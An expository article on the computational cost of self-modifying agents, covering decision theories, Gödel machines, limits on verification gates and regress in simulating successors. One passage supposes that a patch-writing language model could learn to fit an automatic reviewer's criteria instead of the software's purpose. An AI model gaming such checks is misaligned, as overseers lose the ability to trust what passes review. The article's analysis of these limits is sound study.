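# The computational cost of self-modifying agents and of choosing a decision procedure

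## What a self-modifying agent is and what it spends computation on

A self-modifying agent is an agent that can change the program that makes its decisions. Researchers in artificial intelligence and decision theory study such agents because a program that improves its own code might become faster or more capable without a programmer's help, and because a program may find a way to rewrite itself even if its designers never planned for it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski takes seriously the prospect that powerful AI systems will gain access to their own source code or neural weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), and would study self-modification as a precaution even where designers think they have ruled it out.

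An agent that rewrites itself uses computation to find a candidate program, check it and decide how far to trust the check. It usually does this on the same processor that it needs for its ordinary work. To work out how much computation this takes, we first need to know what counts as an agent, a modification and an improvement.

### The agent and its policy

Suppose a parcel sorter has a robot arm, a camera and one small processor. A parcel comes down a chute every ten seconds, and the arm puts it on the north or south belt. A scanner then reports whether that was the right belt, and the camera shows the next label.

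The sorter is an agent in the sense used in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). It picks an action, its environment returns a percept (here the scanner's report and the next label), and the cycle repeats. The *history* is the record of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face, including histories that never come about. The sorter's policy might include the instruction "Follow the label, but after two mistakes in a row on one postcode, send that postcode to the other belt." A sorter with this policy learns from its mistakes without changing its policy, because the rule already covers what to do after a mistake. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. The algorithm's table of preferred actions keeps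 changing, but it follows one policy throughout and does not modify itself.

A *utility function* assigns a number to how well things have gone. The sorter gets 1 for a parcel on the right belt and 0 for a parcel on the wrong one. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later parcel counts than an earlier one. With a factor of 0.9, the current parcel has a weight of 1, the next 0.9, and the one after that 0.81, so the total for a sorter that never errs approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 as it keeps running. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If rain has smudged a label and the sorter assigns an 80% chance to "north", the north belt has an expected utility of 0.8 for that parcel and the south belt 0.2.

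### Actions that also name the next policy

In the textbook model, an agent's actions affect the outside world but don't change the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction by giving every action two parts, an act in the world and the name of the policy that will choose next. If the sorter currently runs policy P1, the action (north, P1) puts the parcel on the north belt and keeps P1 in charge. The action (north, P2) puts the same parcel on the same belt but hands the next decision to P2. P2 then picks an act and names the next policy, which may be P1 again or some P3. A *self-modification* is an action that changes the policy or program in charge of later decisions, and the *successor* is the agent that exists afterwards. The *effective policy* is what an onlooker would see once all the switches have taken effect.

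Actions contain the names of policies rather than the policies themselves, because containing the policies would lead to a contradiction. A policy assigns an action to every history. If actions contained whole policies, there would be more ways of assigning actions to histories than there are policies, yet each of those ways would itself be a policy. The natural choice of name is the text of a computer program, which an interpreter turns into behaviour. Some policies then have no name, so no agent can switch to them. Others have many names, since two quite different programs can give the same action on every history.

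The model is deliberately broad enough to cover the Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. It also covers a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its software, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. The model idealizes the agent's abilities by assuming that it can make any modification at any time and knows what each one does.

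To value (north, P2), the sorter has to forecast a future in which P2 chooses the actions. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that forecasts this way *realistic*. An *ignorant* agent forecasts as if its present policy would go on choosing, so it rates naming P2 and naming P1 equally and may wreck itself by accident. The realistic forecast is the sensible one, and Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification is harmless for a realistic agent that is a perfect maximiser and keeps judging by its present utility function. But the forecast is hard to make, because the sorter must work out what another program would do in situations that neither has met.

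### Running time, and questions that no program settles

The *running time* of a program is the number of elementary steps it takes, usually as a function of the size of its input. To look up a postcode in an unsorted list, the sorter needs at most one comparison for each entry, so a list twice as long takes twice the time. If the belts can jam and the sorter therefore plans several parcels together, the work grows much faster. There are two ways to place one parcel, four ways to place two, and 2ⁿ ways to place n. Each further parcel doubles the work, which is called *exponential growth*. A processor that checks a billion plans a second needs about one second to check all the plans for 30 parcels, and more than 36 years for 60. Doubling the processor's speed lets the sorter plan for only one more parcel in the same time.

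Exponential problems take a lot of computation, but a program with enough time would solve them. A problem is *computable* if some program always stops with the right answer, and a yes-or-no problem is *undecidable* if no such program exists. The classic example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is the halting problem of deciding, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose that a program H always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if it is "loops". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

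An agent that inspects its possible successors quickly runs into the halting problem. For example, no general method can determine whether a new label reader will always return a belt, for every reader that someone might propose. Many programs are still simple enough to prove that they stop. The agent can also test whether a reader answers within a time limit, by running it on a label for two seconds, but the result covers only that label and those two seconds.

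### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Beliefs and a utility function do not settle which option is best, because philosophers disagree about how to connect an option with its outcomes. A *decision theory* is a general account of that connection. Every decision theory gives the same answer for the smudged label, but their answers differ when something in the environment predicts what the agent will do. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

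In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent that can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. It is hard to imagine anyone predicting people this well, but predicting a program this well is almost ordinary, since anyone with a copy of the code can run it and see what it chooses.

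*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks an act by the outcomes it is evidence for. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks an act by what it causes, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An agent that follows CDT therefore takes both and typically gets $1,000, because the predictor expected this and left the box empty.

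Defenders of CDT reply that the problem merely rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because the predictor pays according to the act she foresees, whatever reasoning leads to it. But EDT does badly in the smoking lesion problem, where a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent that follows the plain version of EDT gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news about a lesion it already has or lacks, while a CDT agent smokes and loses nothing by it.

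In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2009) proposed another way of connecting options with outcomes. The agent considers what would follow if its program returned a given output on the input it has received. The consequences include what happens wherever the same program, or an equivalent one, is running, including in the predictor's model of the agent. The agent also still considers possibilities that its input has ruled out. It judges each response by its *prior*, the beliefs it held before it observed anything, which is why the result is called *updateless decision theory* (UDT).

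In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, UDT and EDT agents both take one box. They act differently if the second box is also transparent and the predictor fills it if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even on seeing the million. An EDT agent that sees a full box already knows its contents, so it takes both boxes, as does a CDT agent. Predictors therefore seldom fill the box for either of them. A UDT agent evaluates the possible responses to a full box using its prior, which values leaving the $1,000 at about $990,000 and taking it at about $11,000, so it leaves the $1,000 even when it can see both sums.

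Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, picks one response at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out. On receiving input X, the agent computes for each possible output Y

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E runs over the ways in which the world might unfold, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the program answers X with Y. The agent returns the Y with the highest total. Dai had assumed that responses which are best one by one would also be best together. They need not be. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, the agent sees a coin land and chooses between $10 and $20, and receives nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent treats its two answers as independent and gives probability q to its choosing $20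 on the other side. Then $20 is worth 20q and $10 is worth 10(1 − q), and an agent with q below one third settles for $10. On the other side of the coin it reasons the same way, and its low expectation of itself comes true.

UDT 1.1 removes the fault by choosing the whole policy at once. The agent computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E) for every mapping f from inputs to outputs, finds the best mapping, and follows it whatever input it receives. The coin example has four mappings. "Always $20" pays $20, "always $10" pays $10, and the two mixed ones pay nothing. *UDT1.01*, a series of posts from 2024, compares UDT 1.0 to players who share a goal but get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone because each adjusts only its own move.

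### Theories, procedures and the sorter's processor

A *decision procedure* is a program that selects an action, using a definite amount of time and memory. None of these four theories is a program, but this is easy to miss because authors often present a theory in the form of an algorithm. Dai describes UDT as a brute-force search over outputs "for simplicity", and expects a real system to use something cleverer. The search also relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" (McAllister's M) to supply the probabilities. Dai grants that the agent is not *logically omniscient*, which would mean knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs without having to compute it. He leaves the design of the subroutine as an open problem, so its running time cannot be stated.

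One theory can also have many procedures. The sorter could maximise expected utility by computing fresh probabilities for each smudged label, by consulting a table it filled in overnight, or by using a rule of thumb that nearly always agrees with the long calculation. Under the theory, these procedures differ only in how often they pick the right belt, but the computation they require may differ by a factor of a thousand.

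Suppose the sorter's present label reader takes eight of the ten seconds between parcels, so that choosing an act uses most of the processor's time. Someone proposes a reader that needs only two seconds. Judging this change to the chooser is a second use of computation. A trial on 10,000 stored labels takes 20,000 seconds of computing, and since the sorter has only two seconds to spare per parcel, the trial would take nearly 28 hours. A trial on 100 labels would take 17 minutes but would miss most rare errors. Finding a proof that the two readers always agree might take a minute, or the search might never succeed. Choosing between these methods of judging is a third use of computation, and it has to share the same two spare seconds per parcel.

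Everitt and colleagues' model cannot represent any of this. If the two readers assign the same belt to every label, they are two names for one policy, and switching between them has no value. A faster sorter cannot gain utility by handling more parcels either, because the model assumes that percepts do not depend on modifications. Everitt and colleagues count as beneficial those rewrites that save computation time while leaving behaviour essentially the same, but no utility function in the model can reflect that benefit. The agent also cannot improve its decisions, since it starts from an optimal policy and uses no computation to find it. A real sorter's starting policy is limited by its designers' resources and its processor. The sorter's main reason to rewrite itself is to decide faster, or to decide better within the same ten seconds, and neither gain exists in a model where thinking uses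 no resources.

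## How the cost grows when modifications lead to further modifications

When thinking takes time, the size of an agent's forecast matters, and the option of rewriting itself makes the forecast much larger. Suppose the parcel sorter has two acts, north and south, and two percepts, "right belt" and "wrong belt". Either act may lead to either percept, so the sorter has four cases to consider when it looks one parcel ahead. Each case leads to four more at the next parcel, so a full look-ahead over ten parcels has 4¹⁰ paths, or about a million. A processor that checks a billion paths a second finishes in about a thousandth of a second.

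In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action also names the agent's next policy. If the sorter can pair each of its two actions with any of 16 names, it has 2 × 16 = 32 actions, each with two possible percepts. That makes 64 cases per step and 64¹⁰ paths over ten steps, or about 10¹⁸, which would take the same processor more than 36 years. If any computer program can serve as a name, the list of actions is infinite. Everitt and colleagues show that an optimal policy still exists in that case, but a search through every action would never end.

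A sensible forecast needs far fewer than 64¹⁰ paths. Once the sorter has handed control to policy P2, P2 chooses the next action. If the policies involve no randomness, the sorter has 32 first actions to compare and only the percepts branch after that, which leaves 32 × 2¹⁰ = 32,768 paths. To follow any of them, though, the sorter must work out what its successor would do at every step. This is quick if P2 is a lookup table. If P2 plans ahead by comparing successors of its own, every step of the sorter's forecast includes working through one of P2's forecasts.

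### Simulating a successor that simulates its own successors

Suppose an agent judges m candidate successors by running each of them, and each candidate judges m further candidates in the same way. The agent then runs m simulations at the first level, m² at the second and mᵈ at depth d. With 16 candidates and five levels, the deepest level alone requires more than a million simulations. At two seconds each, they would take the sorter's processor 24 days if it did nothing else.

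The same growth appears when agents model one another. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) describes an agent that plans by modelling a second agent, which may also be modelling the first. With M models at each level and l levels, the agent has to solve on the order of Mˡ planning problems. Unlimited nesting is not computable, so the framework stops at level zero, where an agent treats the other's actions as noise. This keeps the work finite, but the agent may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. A self-modifying agent that treats its distant successors as noise might likewise fail to predict what they will do.

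Nested reasoning can avoid exponential growth in computation. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the agent has one model of the other agent at each level and reuses its results. To plan at level k, it solves each lower level once for each agent, so the work grows in proportion to k. Planning at level five requires solving ten planning problems, compared with about a million if there were 16 models per level. A self-modifying agent could save work in the same way if many of its candidates would consider the same later candidates, but it would save little if every branch led to a new program.

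Another way to end the regress is to stop at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies games in which players submit programs that can run one another. In an earlier design by Oesterheld, a program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and cooperates only if the opponent does. Two such programs call each other, but the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average. With three players, each program has two others to run, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, and the tenth generation has about 357 simulations for every one at the start. This growing set of simulations, which Cooper and colleagues call a "hydra of simulations", may never finish running.

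Their remedy is to give every program the same sequence of random numbers, which sets a maximum depth for the whole tree. Each simulated program receives the sequence with its beginning removed, so it has a lower limit than its caller. The programs then halt with probability 1, but they may need a lot of computation to do so. With three players and a depth of ten, running every simulation afresh takes 4¹⁰ runs, about a million. Storing and reusing the results would cut this to about 30.

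An agent might try to avoid the regress by running its own program to see what it will decide. It can have its own code, as follows from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates. For any computable function f that turns one program text into another, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. For example, if f turns a text x into the program "print x", then e prints its own text.

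A program cannot simulate its own full run, step by step, within its own time limit. Suppose a program stops after t steps and uses such a simulation to reach its answer. The simulation takes at least t steps, and using the result takes at least one more, so the program would take more than t steps, which is a contradiction. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes the regress behind this, in which predicting oneself completely requires predicting oneself predicting oneself, and so on.

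*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) shows that any general method for predicting decisions, even one that skips steps, must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. The proof adapts the halting-problem argument by adding a time limit T and treating a program that hasn't answered by then as having answered "no". If one method could always predict a program's answer within T, a programmer could use it to write a program that predicts its own answer and gives the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong. An agent can still predict particular successors quickly, such as one that follows a lookup table.

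A checker may fail to establish a fact about a program even when the fact has a short proof. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers deterministic systems that are accurate and trusted, and that may answer "don't know". For any such system and any time limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but when asked whether it does, the system answers "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

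### Four meanings of "resource explosion"

The claim that self-modification causes a "resource explosion" can mean four things: the agent has more options to consider, it has more to verify, its successors need more resources, or it goes through ever more levels of deliberation. Evidence for one of these may not support the others.

The set-up directly implies only that the number of options grows. A full look-ahead tree has more branches when an action can specify more than one policy.

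How much the agent has to verify depends on what the rewrite does and how the agent checks it. A new label reader is one program to test, but a new program for approving label readers is harder to judge because the sorter has to consider every reader that program might approve. If the sorter checks those readers one at a time, the work may never end. The sorter would avoid this if it could find a single proof that covered all of them.

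If an agent must decide whether to consider a rewrite, then whether that decision needs more thought, and so on, each question adds a level of deliberation. An agent can avoid this by following a fixed rule for when to stop, which limits it to the number of levels its designers gave it.

Nothing in the set-up makes successors larger or slower, either. One rewrite can speed up every later decision and shorten the testing of later rewrites. The sorter's proposed label reader would save six seconds per parcel. If the sorter adopts it after the 20,000-second trial, it recovers the trial time after 3,334 parcels, or a little over nine hours. It also has eight spare seconds per parcel instead of two, so its next trial of the same size takes about seven hours instead of nearly 28.

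In one experiment with a self-rewriting program, costs both rose and fell. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit its own code over 15 rounds. The agent changed the program that calls its language models and gives them tools, but the models stayed the same. In each round, the best version so far studied the record of earlier versions and wrote the next one, which then went through a set of tests. The average cost per test problem began at $1.91, reached $2.70 in the fourth round, fell to $1.58 in the twelfth and ended at $1.70. Meanwhile, the agent's success rate on 50 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 51%.

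The final agent was cheaper than the first even though it processed more text per problem. However, Robeyns and colleagues selected for economy by basing half of each version's score on test results, a quarter on cost and a quarter on speed. A score that ignored cost might have led to more expensive agents. The figures also come from one run with small sets of problems, so chance may explain some of the variation.

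The search cost about $7,000. The final agent saves 21 cents per problem, so it would have to attempt more than 33,000 problems before the savings covered this. The higher success rate could justify the expense much sooner, depending on what a solved problem is worth.

### Keeping the number of options down

A designer can fix the list of modifications in advance. To avoid a "recursive explosion of possible actions", Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport start from a fixed set of actions and mark some of them as self-modifying. Each marked action comes with a list of the policy entries it changes, where an entry pairs an observation with the agent's response to it.

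A small example shows how fast the number of policies would grow. With two observations and two acts, there are 2² = 4 policies. If each action combined an act with a choice of one of those four policies, there would be 2 × 4 = 8 actions and 8² = 64 policies. If the choice were instead among those 64, there would be 128 actions and 128² = 16,384 policies, and one more round would give over a billion policies.

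With a fixed list, the agent has the same number of actions at every step. The number of paths still grows exponentially as the agent looks further ahead, but it grows more slowly with a shorter list. If the list has only one name, the sorter is equivalent to an ordinary agent, with 4¹⁰ paths over ten steps. However, an agent with a fixed list cannot make a useful rewrite that its designers left out.

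The agent can also treat policies with the same outward behaviour as a single policy. Demski assumes that two policies have the same expected utility if they have the same effective policy. If policy names don't affect the score, the sorter can group its 64¹⁰ paths into 4¹⁰ sets, one for each sequence of acts and percepts.

It may be hard to tell which policies are equivalent, since no program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Cooper and colleagues face a similar problem in determining whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers, so they check whether the program reads those numbers, which is easy to detect. A self-modifying agent could likewise merge only programs it can easily show to be equivalent, though it would miss some.

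Merging programs that behave the same way also hides differences in their running time. Demski thinks it is unfair for a decision problem to penalise an agent for the type of processor it runs on. But the sorter would replace its label reader because the new one is faster, so a designer who groups programs by behaviour should keep the fastest known program in each group.

Another option is to restrict what a rewrite can change. For one theorem, Demski assumes that each self-modifying action changes exactly one policy entry, for an observation other than the one the agent is facing. The new response cannot itself be a self-modification, so one rewrite cannot force another.

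Suppose the sorter's policy assigns one of the two belts to each of 1,000 postcodes. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ complete policies. While the sorter handles one postcode, however, it can set only one of the other 999 to north or south, which gives 1,998 possible settings. These are easy to search, but the restriction rules out a new label reader, which may change the response to thousands of labels at once.

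Demski accepts that the restriction is severe and expects a much weaker one would be enough. Some limit would probably remain for agents that learn from experience, because they can never see all the consequences of a rewrite that permanently changes infinitely many later decisions.

### Buteau's argument that the cost compounds

Trevor Buteau, an independent researcher, argues in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself* (2026) that some agents would have their own reasons to avoid long chains of modification. His web page for the paper lists it as peer-reviewed and accepted for the conference AGI-26.

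The argument concerns agents built on *active inference*, a theory of perception and action. Such an agent has a model with four parts: how hidden states of the world produce observations, how those states change, which observations the agent prefers, and what state it believes the world starts in. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how much the observations the agent expects differ from those it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state of the world. For the sorter, a plan has high risk if it will probably lead to many "wrong belt" reports, and high ambiguity if it involves hard-to-read labels.

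Buteau treats self-modification as an action that changes part of the agent's model, and the agent scores it like any other action. To score a change in its perception, the agent has to predict what its successor would observe. An exact simulation would take too much computation, so the agent extrapolates from its present model and remains somewhat uncertain. Buteau argues that this uncertainty adds at least Cd² to the ambiguity, where C is a constant and d is a statistical distance between the old and new ways of perceiving. Doubling d therefore quadruples this minimum.

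For a chain of modifications, the first agent evaluates every successor from its own starting point. Suppose that each modification moves perception a distance δ in the same direction. The successor after t steps is then at distance tδ, so the lower bound for T steps is

Cδ²(1² + 2² + … + T²) ≈ CT³δ²/3.

For ten steps this comes to 385Cδ², compared with 10Cδ² if every step took only as much computation as the first. The cubic growth depends on the changes all going in the same direction. If they go in random directions, the distance grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, and the total grows as the square of T. If the agent keeps returning close to where it began, the bound grows no faster than T.

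The result requires the agent to use expected free energy for every choice, including how much effort to spend on simulation. The agent must also lack the spare computation to simulate its successor exactly, and the changes must affect something it would observe. Even then, the compounding applies to a chain that the first agent evaluates in advance. The agent could instead make one small change and leave the next decision to its successor, which would measure distance from its own model. Ten such decisions would have a combined bound of only 10Cδ². Buteau acknowledges that the bound "prices one modification at one decision". The argument therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid committing to a long plan of changes, but much less reason to avoid drifting by small steps.

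The proof also does not establish that the uncertainty grows with the square of the change. If exact simulation takes too much computation, it follows only that some uncertainty will remain. An agent that designed its successor's perceptual model might know that model exactly, however much it differed from the old one.

Buteau's tests do not close this gap. They use small artificial models with 3 to 12 hidden states, and the main measure compares the old perceptual model with the new one, as if the agent had predicted no change. For small changes, that measure must mathematically be about half the squared distance, so a square law was guaranteed. A more direct estimate of the uncertainty grew roughly as d⁴·⁵. If that pattern holds for smaller changes, the estimate eventually falls below Cd² for any fixed C, because d⁴·⁵ shrinks much faster than d² as d approaches zero. In that case, the result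 would not support Buteau's conclusion that the real cost lies above the bound.

The compounding result covers only changes to perception. Other changes can increase risk, and Buteau derives a separate bound for them. That bound applies only to an agent that already expects outcomes close to those it prefers. A radical rewrite may lower the risk for an agent that expects to fail. Buteau has not yet tested whether an agent would choose smaller modifications over larger ones, and notes that current deep learning lacks the properties the argument depends on.

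Expected free energy also doesn't measure computing time. If the sorter's new label reader gives the same probabilities as the old one in a quarter of the time, none of the four parts of the model changes, so the distance d and the bound are both zero. This holds for any number of such speed-ups in a row.

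## Testing a single proposed modification

Suppose someone gives the sorter code for a new label reader and claims that it produces the same probabilities as the old one in a quarter of the time. That would be an obvious improvement, but the sorter first has to check that the probabilities are the same. To decide whether to install the code, it needs a *gate*, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed modification.

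The sorter could look for a proof that the new reader is better, and such a proof could cover labels the sorter has never seen. The sorter could also run the new reader under a time limit, either on every case that counts towards the score or on a sample of them.

### Waiting for a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs once, for T time steps. Part of its software interacts with the outside world, and this part can be any ordinary learning program. The rest is a *proof searcher*, which shares the processor and looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher itself.

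The designer supplies the axioms for the proofs. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the memory held at the first step, how the environment may respond, and what the machine should maximise, usually its expected total reward over the rest of its life. They also assign each instruction a penalty, so the machine can put a value on a rewrite that only saves time, which is impossible in Everitt and colleagues' model. The axioms also describe the initial software that contains them. This self-reference causes no problem, because a program can include the means to print its own text.

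The searcher runs short programs, called *proof techniques*, that build a proof line by line. A technique can copy in an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, or record the current contents of part of the memory. Recording is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it does. Techniques can only add valid lines, so the machine never has to check a finished proof.

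A technique can also write a program that would carry out some rewrite. It then tries to prove a *target theorem* about that program:

u(switch on at time t₁) > u(switch off at time t₁).

Here u is expected utility, and t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If the technique finds the proof early enough, the machine turns the switch on and hands control to the rewriting program, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher and the axioms. If the proof arrives too close to t₁, the machine leaves the switch off and keeps searching.

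With the switch off, the machine keeps running its present software, which includes a searcher that may later find a better rewrite. So if the sorter proves the target theorem for a two-second reader, it has proved that adopting this reader now is better than waiting for a one-second reader.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows directly. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. He concludes that the machine cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The same proof covers later rewrites, since the value of switching includes everything the rewritten machine will do afterwards.

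The theorem uses "optimal" in a narrow sense. It compares switching with waiting for one particular searcher that uses one particular set of axioms, not with the best program the hardware could run. Requiring the axioms to be consistent is also a weak condition. An axiom that gives the wrong cost for an instruction may contradict none of the others, and the sorter could then prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. Most importantly, the theorem applies only once a proof has been found, so it does not guarantee that the machine will ever change its code.

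### How long the search takes

Schmidhuber bounds the search time. The searcher assigns each proof technique a share of the time, with larger shares for shorter techniques. For example, if techniques are written in a language with 16 instructions, one that is l instructions long might get a share of 16⁻ˡ. The searcher works in phases, each about twice as long as the last, and in each phase it runs every technique with a large enough share for a time proportional to that share. A technique with share P that needs f steps to write its proof therefore succeeds after roughly f/P search steps.

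Suppose a technique of ten instructions could prove the target theorem for the new label reader in 1,000 steps. Its share of the search time is 16⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 1.1 trillion, so the search takes about 10¹⁵ steps. At a billion steps a second, a processor would need about 13 days. If the shortest successful technique had 20 instructions and also took 1,000 steps, the same processor would need about 38 billion years.

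This search is optimal in the sense used in complexity theory. If the fastest technique needs f(k) steps to find a proof of difficulty k, the searcher needs O(f(k)) steps, meaning at most some constant times f(k). The constant is about 1/P, which the notation omits because it does not depend on k. Schmidhuber himself criticises earlier designs by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter for constant factors that are typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Their search procedures cannot change, whereas a Gödel machine may reduce the constant by rewriting its searcher, although it must use its original searcher to find the proof for the first such rewrite.

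Some useful proofs may be short, because the machine only has to establish whether switching or waiting has the greater expected utility, without calculating either value. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The change takes almost no time compared with the machine's lifetime, so it is clearly worthwhile whatever the exact utilities are. If the sorter's new reader is the old one without a redundant calculation, a proof that they agree might take a page. If the new reader is a neural network trained from scratch, there may be no short proof, and perhaps no proof at all.

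Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time would have to pass up some improvements. A real machine also passes up those whose proofs it cannot finish in time. Programmers install new software every day because it did well in tests, and they are often right to. This makes it hard to accept Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying about the missed improvements, which is that people cannot do much without a proof either.

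His better argument for proof is that an agent with a single life cannot test how a policy performs over a lifetime without spending that lifetime on the test. A proof could establish how the policy would perform while the agent still had time to use the result.

### An attempt to build a Gödel machine

In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) worked on how to build a Gödel machine. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, later described the state of the work to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His design has a Solver that interacts with the world, a Searcher that looks for provably good rewrites of any of the three parts, including itself, and a Scheduler that divides the processor's time between the other two.

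Steunebrink built a platform called Sleight, on which a running program can read and change its own code and memory. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself. Sleight also avoids the infinite regress that seems to arise when a program examines the interpreter running it, which would need a second interpreter to run the first, a third to run the second, and so on. It uses one interpreter and a stack of that interpreter's saved states, and the program moves up or down a level by taking a state off the stack or adding one.

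Steunebrink regarded this part of the problem as solved, but not the proofs. To prove anything about the machine, the Searcher needs a formal description of how Sleight works, inside a program that Sleight is running. Steunebrink was still writing that description. He thought that Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, might be an obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that the thing they reason about does not change, and here it would be a running program that contained the prover.

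Steunebrink therefore described a place to run a Gödel machine, but he did not report any rewrite that the machine had proved and carried out. He was also working on a different architecture, AERA, meant to grow from a small seed program. He expected that people would have to test and correct such agents as they grew, much as schools do with children. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a workable Gödel machine remained out of reach until agents based on large language models arrived. Those agents mostly test a modification instead of proving that it will help.

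### A program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted

A longer search or better axioms would let a Gödel machine find more improvements, but it could never find them all without also accepting some bad modifications. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of this kind for every automatic gate.

Each program has a *true score* of 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. A modification is an improvement if the new program has a higher score than the old one. A gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts all of them. A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but no gate can be both sound and complete (Theorem 1).

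Suppose some gate did. Let the old program, p, output 0 and halt, so its score is 0. Let the new program, q, contain a copy of the gate. Given the input 0, q runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can refer to its own text, and q always halts because the gate always halts.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

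The argument uses the same technique as the proof that no program solves the halting problem. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute. Their version adds an explicit example where the decision fails. The argument also works for many other scores, including expected reward, as long as the score depends only on what a program computes and can take at least two different values. It does not extend to a score that rewards speed for its own sake, because two programs can compute the same thing at different speeds.

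Programmers do not normally write anything like q, but a system that proposes modifications may learn to predict the gate's verdicts. For example, a language model that writes patches might get feedback on which ones an automatic reviewer accepts, and its patches might then come to fit the reviewer's criteria more than the software's purpose. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to construct, but the gate would still give the wrong verdict on q if someone happened to propose it.

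A verdict on every proposal may be too much to ask, so Theorem 2 covers a *searcher*, which receives a generator of proposals and only has to return one improvement if the generator contains any. No searcher can always do this, even if it can read the generator's code. The generator's first proposal is a program that runs the searcher, outputs 0 if the searcher returns that very program, and outputs 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is p. If the searcher returns the first program, it has chosen one that scores 0. If it returns anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

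Letting the gate flip coins does not help either. Suppose a gate accepted every improvement with probability at least two thirds, accepted anything else with probability at most one third, and halted for every sequence of flips. Then only finitely many sequences could matter for each proposed modification. A deterministic program could try them all, add up the probability that the gate accepts, and accept if the total is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out. This result is Proposition 1 in Moser and colleagues' paper.

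The theorems do not limit a gate that consults a person, because the model covers only procedures that a program can carry out. Even so, a person might do no better with q.

### Why a gate that requires proof misses infinitely many improvements

The Gödel machine is sound if its axioms are true, but it is incomplete. Moser and colleagues show that a test of this kind misses infinitely many improvements, whatever fixed set of axioms it uses.

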